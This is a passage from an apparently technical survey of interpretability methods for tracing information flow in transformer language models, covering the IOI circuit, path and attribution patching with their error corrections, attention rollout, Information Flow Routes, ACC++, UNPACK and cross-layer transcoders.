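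The next step was to patch paths into the Name Movers' queries. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 mattered, and altering their signals made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues named them S-Inhibition heads, because they suppress attention to the subject of the sentence. Paths into the values of these heads led back to a further group, active at the second "John". In the order in which the model runs them, the main steps are:

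| Position | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | Duplicate-token heads (0.1, 3.0) | Attend to the first "John" and write where it is |
| Final "to" | S-Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | Attend to the second "John" and pass that signal to the Name Movers' queries |
| Final "to" | Name Movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | Attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy the name |

A parallel route also detects the repetition. Previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) copy "John" forward one position, and induction heads at the second "John" use that copy to find the first.

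The name "Mary" moves only in the last step. The earlier steps carry information about "John", which affects the answer by changing where the Name Movers copy from. This is an implicit flow, so an analysis that followed only copied content would miss the role of "John".

Wang and colleagues tested what the S-Inhibition heads transmit by patching in their outputs from prompts with a different name, a different position for the first "John", or both. Using a random name but keeping the original position reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Keeping the original name but swapping the positions of "Mary" and the first "John" reduced it to −0.99, which means the model preferred "John". The heads therefore mostly transmit information about position. This seems to be relative position, because lengthening the start of the prompts used for patching didn't change the result.

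### Scoring the circuit

The full circuit has 26 heads, including two Negative Name Movers (10.7 and 11.10), which lower the score of the name they attend to, and eight backup heads. Wang and colleagues discovered the backups when they removed all three Name Movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. They suspect this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network.

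To test the circuit's faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name prompts, and compared the resulting logit difference with the full model's 3.56. The two differed by 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, even though it omits heads that the model uses, so a less complete circuit can score better on faithfulness.

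They therefore also measured completeness. If the circuit contains everything relevant, then removing any set of heads K from both the circuit C and the model M should leave them performing alike:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average logit difference. For random sets and for whole classes of heads, the gap was small. A search that chose heads to make the gap as large as possible found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore missing something, though these sets mixed different kinds of heads and didn't reveal what. A third test, minimality, asks whether each head matters once some set of other heads is gone. All 26 passed, but some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference.

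The circuit also led Wang and colleagues to predict that if the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should confuse it. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" instead lowered it to 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit. Their circuit also explains only what the attention heads do, because they left the MLPs intact throughout, and removing all the MLPs after the first layer makes the model fail the task.

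### Testing a set of paths together

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised path patching from testing single connections to testing any claim that only certain paths matter. The experimenter gives the listed paths the original text and every other path some unrelated text, then measures how much the output changes. The proportion explained is 1 minus the ratio of this change to the change when every path gets unrelated text. It is 100% if the listed paths carry everything relevant.

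They applied this to induction heads. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head predicts B. In the standard account, a previous-token head first marks B as "preceded by A". The induction head at the second A then finds that mark and copies B. The test model had two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. The baseline treated only the paths through two induction heads as unimportant. The standard account explained 28.2% of what those two heads did on ordinary web text.

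The researchers then looked for missing paths. Several first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and pass on a transformed copy of it. Allowing the induction heads to use these copies raised the proportion explained to 48.6%. When the researchers tested each input separately, the proportion explained rose from 64.1% to 86.2% for the values and from 48.7% to 72.6% for the queries, but only from 53.3% to 55.8% for the keys. This suggests that the keys also use tokens before the previous one. The score is strict because it counts every increase or decrease in the loss on individual tokens. Even so, a description of a head's mechanism can be correct and still leave out most of what the head does on real text.

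### Pruning edges automatically

Finding the IOI circuit took many experiments and a lot of judgement about what to patch next. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph G and goes from the output towards the input. At each component, it tries to remove the incoming edges one by one, replacing the signal on an edge with the signal from a corrupted run. It deletes the edge for good if

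D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ

H is the graph that remains so far. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far H's predictions are from the full model's. The user chooses the threshold τ, and a larger τ gives a smaller circuit.

One test of Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

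The architecture determines the exact number of edges, 32,491. Each head has separate query, key and value inputs, and each of these can read from the token embedding and from all 13 components in every earlier layer. Each MLP can read from these same sources and from the 12 heads in its own layer, and the output reads from the embedding and every component. ACDC needs about one forward pass per edge for each prompt, so 100 prompts require over 3 million passes. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, and each pass also takes more compute in a larger model.

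Because deletions are permanent, the order of the tests can affect the result. If either of two edges is enough to produce the answer, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first, since the other still works, and then keeps the second. The resulting circuit reproduces the behaviour but won't show that the model had a redundant edge. ACDC also tends to miss heads that lower the score of the right answer. With logit difference as the measure, it recovered none of these negative heads in the IOI circuit, and with KL divergence it found them only at very small thresholds.

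### Estimating all the effects from a gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, avoids running the model separately for each patch. Let M be the metric, such as a logit difference, as a function of one activation a, and let δ be the change that a patch would make to that activation. The true effect of the patch is M(a + δ) − M(a). A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats M as a straight line near a, gives the estimate

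estimated effect = ∇M(a) · δ

The gradient ∇M(a) is how quickly the metric changes with each number in the activation. One forward pass on each prompt gives δ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Without the gradients, each of these would need its own forward pass.

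Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to edges and called it edge attribution patching, or EAP. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the original and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input of v. This works for all edges at once because the input of v is a sum of earlier outputs, so every edge into v uses the same gradient. GPT-2 small has 157 sources of output and 445 inputs, and multiplying the right pairs gives all 32,491 scores. The user keeps the edges with the largest scores. (Syed and colleagues describe the cost of ACDC as exponential in the number of components, but its algorithm tests each edge at most once.)

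Overall, EAP's circuits agreed with hand-made ones better than ACDC's did. But on a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice the true size. EAP can still rank edges usefully despite such errors if the important ones come out near the top. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

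### When the gradient is close to zero

The estimate fails badly when an activation sits on a flat part of a curve. An attention head choosing between two positions provides a simple case. Let s be the score of the first position minus that of the second. The softmax then gives the first position a weight of

w = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose that attending to the first position instead of the second adds 5 to the logit difference, so M = 5w. On the original prompt, s = 8 and w = 0.9997. The patch lowers s to −2 and w to 0.119, so the true effect is 5 × (0.119 − 0.9997), or −4.40. But the slope of w at s = 8 is only 0.000335, so attribution patching estimates 5 × 0.000335 × (−10), or −0.017. This estimate is about 260 times too small, and the method would probably leave the head out of the circuit.

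Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with EAP-IG, which combines EAP with an older technique called integrated gradients. Instead of using the gradient at the original prompt alone, they average it over several blends of the original and corrupted token embeddings. The score for an edge becomes

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1 to m

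where z and z′ are the embeddings of the two prompts. They found that m = 5 was enough. If s moves evenly from −2 to 8 in the example, five points give an estimate of −3.75, much closer to the truth. On many of their six tasks, the circuits from EAP-IG reproduced GPT-2 small's behaviour better than those from EAP, though exact patching sometimes beat both. Averaging also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the metric. With plain EAP that fails completely, since the divergence is at its minimum of zero on the unpatched model, where its gradient is zero too.

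EAP-IG still needs only one set of passes per blend, however many edges there are. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that the method also still requires a corrupted prompt aligned with the original. Blending the prompts changes every component at once, so an edge's score doesn't estimate the effect of changing that edge alone.

AtP\*, a method by Kramár and colleagues, fixes the attention problem more directly. It recomputes the attention weights that a patched query or key would produce, and uses the gradient only for what comes after the softmax. In the example, this gives exactly −4.40 because everything after the softmax is linear.

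AtP\* also deals with cancellation. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01 and the component looks ten times less important than it is. To disrupt such cancellations, AtP\* uses a step called GradDrop, which sets the gradient through one layer to zero and recomputes the estimates, repeats this for every layer, and then averages the absolute values. GradDrop requires one more backward pass per layer. On Pythia-12B, the two changes made the method miss fewer important components, with most of the improvement coming from the attention fix.

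### Measuring the error in the estimates

Those repairs deal with particular causes of error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, start from the error itself. Extending the Taylor expansion by one term gives

true effect − estimated effect = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. δᵀHδ measures how much the metric curves in the direction of the patch, after the change has passed through the rest of the network.

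Zhang and Wang argue that this downstream response causes most of the error, and that earlier fixes fall short because they use only curvature near the patched component. They compared the network-level curvature for an MLP neuron with f″(z), the second derivative of the neuron's activation function f at its input z. Across three model families, the network-level curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with f″(z) alone produced errors of over 750%, worse than making no correction.

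The comparison shows that f″(z) is useless by itself, but it is weaker evidence that later layers cause most of the error. By the chain rule, the curvature of the metric with respect to z is

M′ · f″(z) + M″ · f′(z)²

where M′ and M″ are derivatives with respect to the neuron's output. The neuron's own curvature is multiplied by M′, the sensitivity of the answer to that neuron, which varies in size and sign from one neuron to another. A poor match with f″(z) could therefore occur even if everything downstream were linear. Another of their results points the same way. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when they patched neurons before the activation function, but only 4.3% when they patched them after it. Much of the error for these neurons thus seems to come from the activation function itself. For the output of an attention head the downstream explanation is more secure, because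 the output goes straight into the residual stream through a linear map.

Either way, the correction requires information about the whole network. The Hessian H would be far too large to write out, but the correction uses only its product with δ. The software computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ, and differentiates the result to get Hδ, which takes one extra backward pass. Adding ½ δᵀHδ to the original estimate removes the leading part of the error.

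The same quantity gives a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimated effect|)

A score near 0 suggests the estimate is sound, while a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

A single correction can fail when the patch is large. In the saturated example above, R is about 5, which correctly indicates a problem, but the correction changes the estimate only from −0.02 to −0.10. The curve is so flat at s = 8 that its second derivative is close to zero too. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the patch into K equal steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each. With five steps, the estimate in the example becomes −4.75, within 8% of the true value.

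Both versions were tested on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table gives their error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
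| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works very well on most of the IOI tests but helps little on factual recall. On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error. More steps may not help there. Integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time, should converge on that head's exact effect as the number of steps grows, but on the same test its error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. Part of the remaining error seems to come from something other than curvature.

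For single heads, the main advantage of one-step correction over integrated gradients is that it takes less compute. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B, while one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on their larger models. On the heads of Pythia-410M, they report an error of 1.0% for one-step correction and 2.9% for AtP\*. This comparison may be unfair to AtP\*, because they had to write their own version of it and they describe GradDrop differently from Kramár and colleagues.

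Better estimates can change which heads enter a circuit. In the IOI task, head 4.11 has the seventh-largest true effect in GPT-2 small, but attribution patching underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the one-step correction moved it up to 12th. (Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, but in the original circuit it is one of the previous-token heads.)

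### Using a few exact measurements

Other fixes, such as RelP (relevance patching), replace the gradients with different propagation coefficients. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) keeps the ordinary gradients and corrects the estimates they produce. On a single prompt, the errors for many components tend to have the same sign, so the paper's method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of components exactly and adds the median error to the estimates for the components it hasn't measured. It then uses its remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates.

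With 256 exact patches per layer, this reduced the average error on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B by 17 to 26%, compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, where 256 patches cover about 1% of a layer's neurons, the reduction was 14 to 18%. The sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings. On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP also had a lower error than the Hessian-vector methods at the settings tested.

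A component's error also tends to recur across prompts of the same kind, so measurements on some prompts can correct the estimate of its average effect on others. For factual recall, this cut the error in the averages by 75 to 79%. For IOI on Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because the researchers had measured heads mainly on prompts where the heads' estimated effects were large. These corrections bring each estimate closer to the effect of patching one component alone. As Zhang and colleagues note, accurate estimates for separate components don't guarantee that the circuit built from them will be faithful when everything else is patched at once.

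## Can information be followed without intervening on the model?

Several methods trace information without intervening on the model. They build a weighted graph from one ordinary forward pass, using only the attention weights and the vectors that components add to the residual stream. Patching usually requires a second prompt, and its result depends on how the experimenter designs that prompt, whereas these graphs work on any text and can take only seconds to compute. However, their weights describe how the model assembled its output and don't measure how that output would change if an edge were cut.

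### Multiplying attention weights

The simplest graphs use only attention weights. In the first layer, a weight on column 2 is a weight on token 2. Higher up, column 2 already holds a mixture of tokens, so Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing the weights back to the input. Both start by averaging the heads of each layer into one attention matrix M and adding the residual connection:

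A = 0.5 M + 0.5 I

Here I is the identity matrix. The formula assumes that each column keeps half of its content and takes the other half from attention, whatever the real proportions are.

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices together, layer by layer, which is the same as multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products. Attention flow instead treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the largest flow that could pass between a token and the top of the network. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe.

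The two can disagree even with three tokens and two layers. Suppose the matrices A contain these invented weights:

| Column being updated | From column 1 | From column 2 | From column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, column 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Layer 1, column 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | – |
| Layer 1, column 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, column 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Information from token 1 can reach the top of column 3 by three paths, depending on which column holds it after layer 1. Rollout multiplies the two numbers on each path and adds the products, which gives token 1 a score of 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.25. Flow adds the smaller number from each path, which gives 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5.

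| Token | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.6 |

Rollout ranks token 2 above token 1, and flow ranks them the other way round because of the path through column 2. That column is 70% token 2, but flow lets token 1 fill the whole pipe leading out of it. Flow is therefore a kind of upper limit, computed for each token separately, and its scores here add up to 1.5. In deeper networks, the paths from one token share pipes, so finding the maximum requires a maximum-flow algorithm, whose running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, left attention flow out of their experiments because it was too slow.

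Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer without a causal mask, which they trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and measured the effect on the probability of the right answer. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for the final layer's raw attention weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a sentiment classifier, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and all three correlated only weakly (0.09, 0.13 and 0.14).

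They also warn that in a model with a causal mask, both methods favour early tokens unless one corrects for how many positions each token can attend to. Neither method uses the model's output in its calculation, so the scores are the same whichever answer one asks about. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes rollout's maps for image models as noisy and identical for every class. In a picture of two dogs, the map can highlight both even when the predicted class fits only one. A high rollout score thus shows that strong attention links a token to the output, but not that the answer depended on that token.

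### What the weights leave out

How much a head copies from a token depends on the length of the token's transformed vector as well as on the attention weight. If a weight of 0.9 falls on a vector of length 0.1, the head adds a vector of length 0.09. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5, more than five times as long. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*.

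A token can receive a large attention weight while contributing almost nothing, as the start marker at the beginning of a text often does. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) compared two ways of dividing credit among tokens on 50 IOI prompts. The start marker ranked as the most important token on 32% of the prompts when they divided credit by attention weight, and on none when they divided it by what each token added to the output.

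*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) chains length-weighted shares across layers, much as rollout chains attention weights, and checks the trace by editing the model's states. When Gemma-3-4B was prompted for the capital of Russia, the trace led from the last column into the "Russia" column in the middle layers. Replacing that column's state with the one from a prompt about Japan changed the answer to "Tokyo" at layers up to 21, but not after. This fits the trace, since information about the country had already reached the later columns by layer 22.

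Measuring a vector's length still leaves out its direction. If two heads add (3, 0) and (−3, 0.1), both vectors are long, but their sum is (0, 0.1). Cutting both heads would change almost nothing, but cutting just one would leave the other's large vector uncancelled in the residual stream.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights in text classifiers correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. Keeping the rest of each network fixed, they also found, for many examples, other weights that favoured quite different words but gave nearly the same output. They argued that the original weights are therefore no more plausible an explanation of the output than these alternatives.

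Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search treats the attention weights as independent of the model, even though other parameters compute them and the trained model might never produce the alternative weights. They instead trained new models to match the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) criticised this test too. A new model that has to repeat the original's mistakes will probably learn the same patterns in the data and therefore attend similarly. If it attends elsewhere, its attention weights may be a second valid explanation.

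The search by Jain and Wallace is most useful for tracing as an intervention. It shows that moving attention to another word often leaves the answer unchanged. This could happen because the original word didn't matter, or because the other word's column held the same information. The original weights would be a misleading record of the flow only in the first case.

Khan and colleagues compared attention weights with knockouts in their encoder that chooses among answer options. Across layers, the attention weight from the markers to the option names tracked the effect of blocking those connections fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Across heads, the correlation was 0.01. No single head changed the result by more than 8.8 percentage points, so there was little difference between heads to predict, but attention weights still would not have helped in choosing which heads to study.

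### Information Flow Routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, build their graph from the vectors themselves. Each node is the residual stream at one position, just after an attention layer or an MLP, and its value is the sum of the vectors that arrive there. After an attention layer, the sum at position i is

y = xᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ aʰᵢⱼ xⱼ Wʰ

After an attention layer, there is one term for the column's previous content and one for each pair of head h and source position j. After an MLP, there are only two terms, the previous content and the MLP's output. This decomposition treats layer normalisation as a fixed linear map.

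The importance of a term z depends on how close it is to the whole sum y:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

importance(z, y) = proximity(z, y) / (total proximity of all terms)

The notation ‖y‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in y. For example, the vectors (4, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 0) add up to (3, 2). The first two each have a proximity of 2 and so an importance of 50%. The third has an importance of zero because it points away from the sum. Cutting it would still change the sum to (4, 2), so an edge with zero importance can affect what later layers receive.

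To extract the routes, the algorithm starts at the top of the last column. It keeps each incoming edge whose importance exceeds a threshold τ, moves down to the nodes those edges come from, and repeats. Ferrando and Voita used thresholds between 0.01 and 0.04. The threshold applies to each sum separately, so the algorithm keeps a chain of three edges with an importance of 5% each, even though the product of those importances is only about 0.01%.

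The method took 5 seconds on 50 IOI examples, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC. Its speed advantage over edge attribution patching would be much smaller, because that method needs only three passes. The routes it found in GPT-2 small consisted mostly of heads from the known IOI circuit, plus several that were active on nearly every prompt. These general-purpose heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita looked only at the difference from prompts with three unrelated names.

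Ferrando and Voita got a less expected result on the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". Earlier researchers had found the circuit by patching in activations from prompts whose first year ended in "01". Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were important on those prompts too, and became less important only when the year ended in "00". They take this as evidence that patching is fragile, because its results depend on the chosen prompt. But their method measures how much a head contributes on one prompt, while patching measures the effect of swapping in the head's output from another. A head can contribute equally on both prompts while copying "17" on one and "01" on the other, so swapping its outputs could still change the answer.

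Because the method needs no contrasting prompts, Ferrando and Voita could also apply it to Llama 2-7B on 1,000 ordinary web sentences. Heads that read mostly from the previous token were nearly always the most important in their layers. Other heads in the lower layers joined the pieces of split words. Some heads that contributed little on general text became important for code, addition or languages other than English. The pattern of importances also revealed the part of speech of function words such as prepositions, but not of content words. They note that MLPs tend to score higher than heads because the method splits up the attention layer but leaves each MLP whole.

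One claimed advantage of building the graph without interventions is that self-repair can't distort the results, since nothing is removed. For the same reason, the graph can't show whether self-repair would occur if a component were removed, as it did in the indirect object identification (IOI) task when backup heads took over from the Name Movers. A heavy edge therefore shows that a vector made up much of a sum on this run, but not what would happen if the edge were cut, because that depends on how the rest of the model would respond.

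Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared the method with intervention-based ones in *MIB*. They built circuits of many sizes from each method's edge scores, replaced everything outside the circuit with its value on an altered prompt, and measured how far the circuit's behaviour was from the full model's, so lower results are better.

| Task and model | Random edges | Information Flow Routes | EAP-IG |
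|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Harder science questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

Information Flow Routes did worse than random edges in three of the eleven combinations of task and model, and far worse than EAP-IG in all eleven. The comparison favours EAP-IG, which uses the altered prompts when scoring edges. Information Flow Routes probably fills its small circuits with components that are needed for every prompt. On a model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known IOI circuit, the two methods distinguished the circuit's edges from the others equally well (0.71 each, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

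### Why a head attends where it does

Information Flow Routes takes the attention weights as given. It follows what a head copies but can't show why the Name Movers attend to "Mary", which is the main implicit flow in that circuit. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace this other half with a method called ACC++. The score that determines how much position d attends to position s is

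score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

where Ω combines the head's query and key matrices. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple parts, turns this into

score = Σₖ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

Each k is a separate channel of strength σₖ. It raises the score when the vector at d points along uₖ and the vector at s points along vₖ. Each of these vectors is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so every pairing of an earlier component with a channel is a possible signal. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, 118 earlier components and 64 channels give 7,552 candidates at position d alone.

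ACC++ uses integrated gradients to rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight. It then removes them in order, recalculating the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the edges of the graph, and ACC++ repeats the procedure at the heads that sent them. It recalculates the softmax because a signal that raises the scores of all positions equally doesn't change the attention weights. An earlier paper, *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), also used singular vectors but measured contributions to the score before the softmax.

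An edge in this graph has a narrow causal meaning. Removing the whole set of signals, with everything else held at its recorded value, would largely stop the head from attending to that position. The calculation doesn't run the rest of the model, so it can't show whether the answer would change. Franco and colleagues tested that separately on IOI and found that removing the signals changed performance more than removing random signals did, even though it barely altered the residual stream. They also report that the traced circuits overlap with those found by patching about as much as the circuits from their previous method, ACC, did. The new graphs are much smaller than ACC's, averaging 154 edges instead of 639 for IOI in GPT-2 small, and 215 instead of 7,086 in Gemma-2-2B.

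The signals can differ even when the heads are the same. In GPT-2 small, Name Mover head 9.9 receives different signals depending on whether the correct name comes first or second in the sentence. When it comes second, four heads mark it with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Such labels are only suggestive. Franco and colleagues tested whether each label fitted the signal's strongest examples better than it fitted random text, and 63% passed in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2-2B.

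They also traced how Gemma-2-2B completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The MLP in layer 17 writes a signal at "is" that makes head 18.5 attend to "Dallas", and this head then brings "Austin" to the last position. ACC++ does not follow signals back through MLPs, so the trace doesn't show what made the MLP write that signal. ACC++ also does not follow the content that heads copy.

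### One graph for copying and attending

Chen and colleagues combine both halves in a method called UNPACK, which also traces information through MLPs. It relies on the fact that in both heads and MLPs, scores determine selection weights and the output is a weighted sum of values. The values come from source positions in a head and from neurons in an MLP.

UNPACK starts with each component's direct contribution to the logit of the chosen answer and passes this contribution backwards as credit. At each component, it divides the credit among the positions or neurons according to how far each one pushed the output in the relevant direction. It then passes each share to the earlier components that produced the value and the score. For an attention head, one third of the share goes back through the query, one third through the key and one third through the value. UNPACK repeats this until the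 credit reaches the input tokens.

Splitting the credit into equal thirds is a convention. Even if a head would attend to the same position regardless of its query, the query would still get a third of the credit. Another choice is how to handle contributions that nearly cancel. Contributions of 10 and −9 add up to 1, so dividing by their sum would give shares of 1,000% and −900%, which later steps could inflate further. UNPACK prevents this by keeping the divisor to at least 80% of the sum of the absolute values, here 15.2, which gives shares of 66% and −59%. Without such a minimum, the token scores were no better than chance, though the exact percentage made little difference.

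Chen and colleagues compared the graph's edge weights with interventions in five Pythia models. They subtracted a component's output from the input of all later attention layers, or of all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Among components in the same layer, the rank correlation between edge weights and this decline averaged between 0.72 and 0.96. So cutting all of a component's outgoing edges usually matters if their weights are large, at least on average text. The experiment didn't test single edges on single prompts. The researchers also chose components from across the range of weights, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

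The token scores did well too. On 300 sentences, Chen and colleagues deleted tokens from most to least important and then in the reverse order, and measured the difference in how the predicted word's probability fell. UNPACK scored 0.085, Information Flow Routes 0.084 and a random order −0.001. Information Flow Routes can therefore find important tokens well even where its circuits are poor. But its scores don't distinguish between answers. On prompts with three different names, it assigned a name 7.2% of the credit whether the prediction was that name or another. UNPACK assigned 23.9% when the prediction was that name and 8.7% when it was another.

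On IOI prompts, UNPACK recovered the connections that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching. The S-Inhibition heads were typically the strongest input to the Name Movers' queries, but only the tenth strongest to their keys. These rankings leave out layer 0, whose heads received a lot of credit on every prompt, whether or not it repeated a name. Chen and colleagues suggest that such heads act like a constant bias, and that one can recognise them by comparing credit with and without the task. That comparison again requires a matched second prompt.

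The comparison can also mislead. Duplicate-token head 3.0's share of the credit reaching the S-Inhibition heads fell from 4.39% to 0.21% when no name was repeated, as expected. Head 0.1's share rose from 10.82% to 14.65%, so by this test it looks like a constant bias. But Wang and colleagues had used patching to identify it as another head that detects the repeated name. It may write about the same amount on both kinds of prompt, with only the content changing.

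## How is information followed through MLPs and individual features?

Path patching and Information Flow Routes treat each MLP as a single unit. They can show that the MLP in layer 17 contributes to an answer, but the vector it writes at each position may contain information about a city, a verb's tense and the language of the text. An edge from that MLP to a later head shows that something passed between them without showing which information it was. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) add in *Circuit Tracing* that large components do many unrelated jobs in different texts, so even a correct account of a component on one task may not explain much about what it does elsewhere.

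An MLP can be divided into neurons. It multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The function's outputs are the activations of the neurons. The second matrix contains a fixed vector for each neuron, which the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. UNPACK already passes credit through these neurons, but many of them respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers have therefore trained additional networks to re-express a model's activity as features, which are units that are active on few inputs and often match a concept people can name.

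### Replacing the MLPs

The most common of these networks, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), breaks a state into features and then rebuilds the same state from them. This helps to show what the state contains, but not how an MLP computed it. A transcoder instead reads an MLP's input and learns to predict its output, so its features can stand in for the MLP's neurons. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

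aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = Σₖ Dₖₗ aₖ, over all k ≤ l

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, and aₗ lists the activations of that layer's features. JumpReLU keeps a number if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The matrix Dₖₗ holds what the features of layer k add at layer l, and ŷₗ is the resulting estimate of the MLP's output. Training reduces the squared error of these estimates plus a penalty for active features. The penalty keeps the number of active features at each token to only about a hundred. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer test model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024.

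Letting each feature write to many layers makes the graphs much simpler, because one feature can replace a set of similar features, one in every layer. It can also hide a step. Suppose the MLP in layer 3 writes a signal that the MLP in layer 5 always turns into a second signal. A layer-3 feature can learn to write both signals, and the graph will then show one step where the model takes two.

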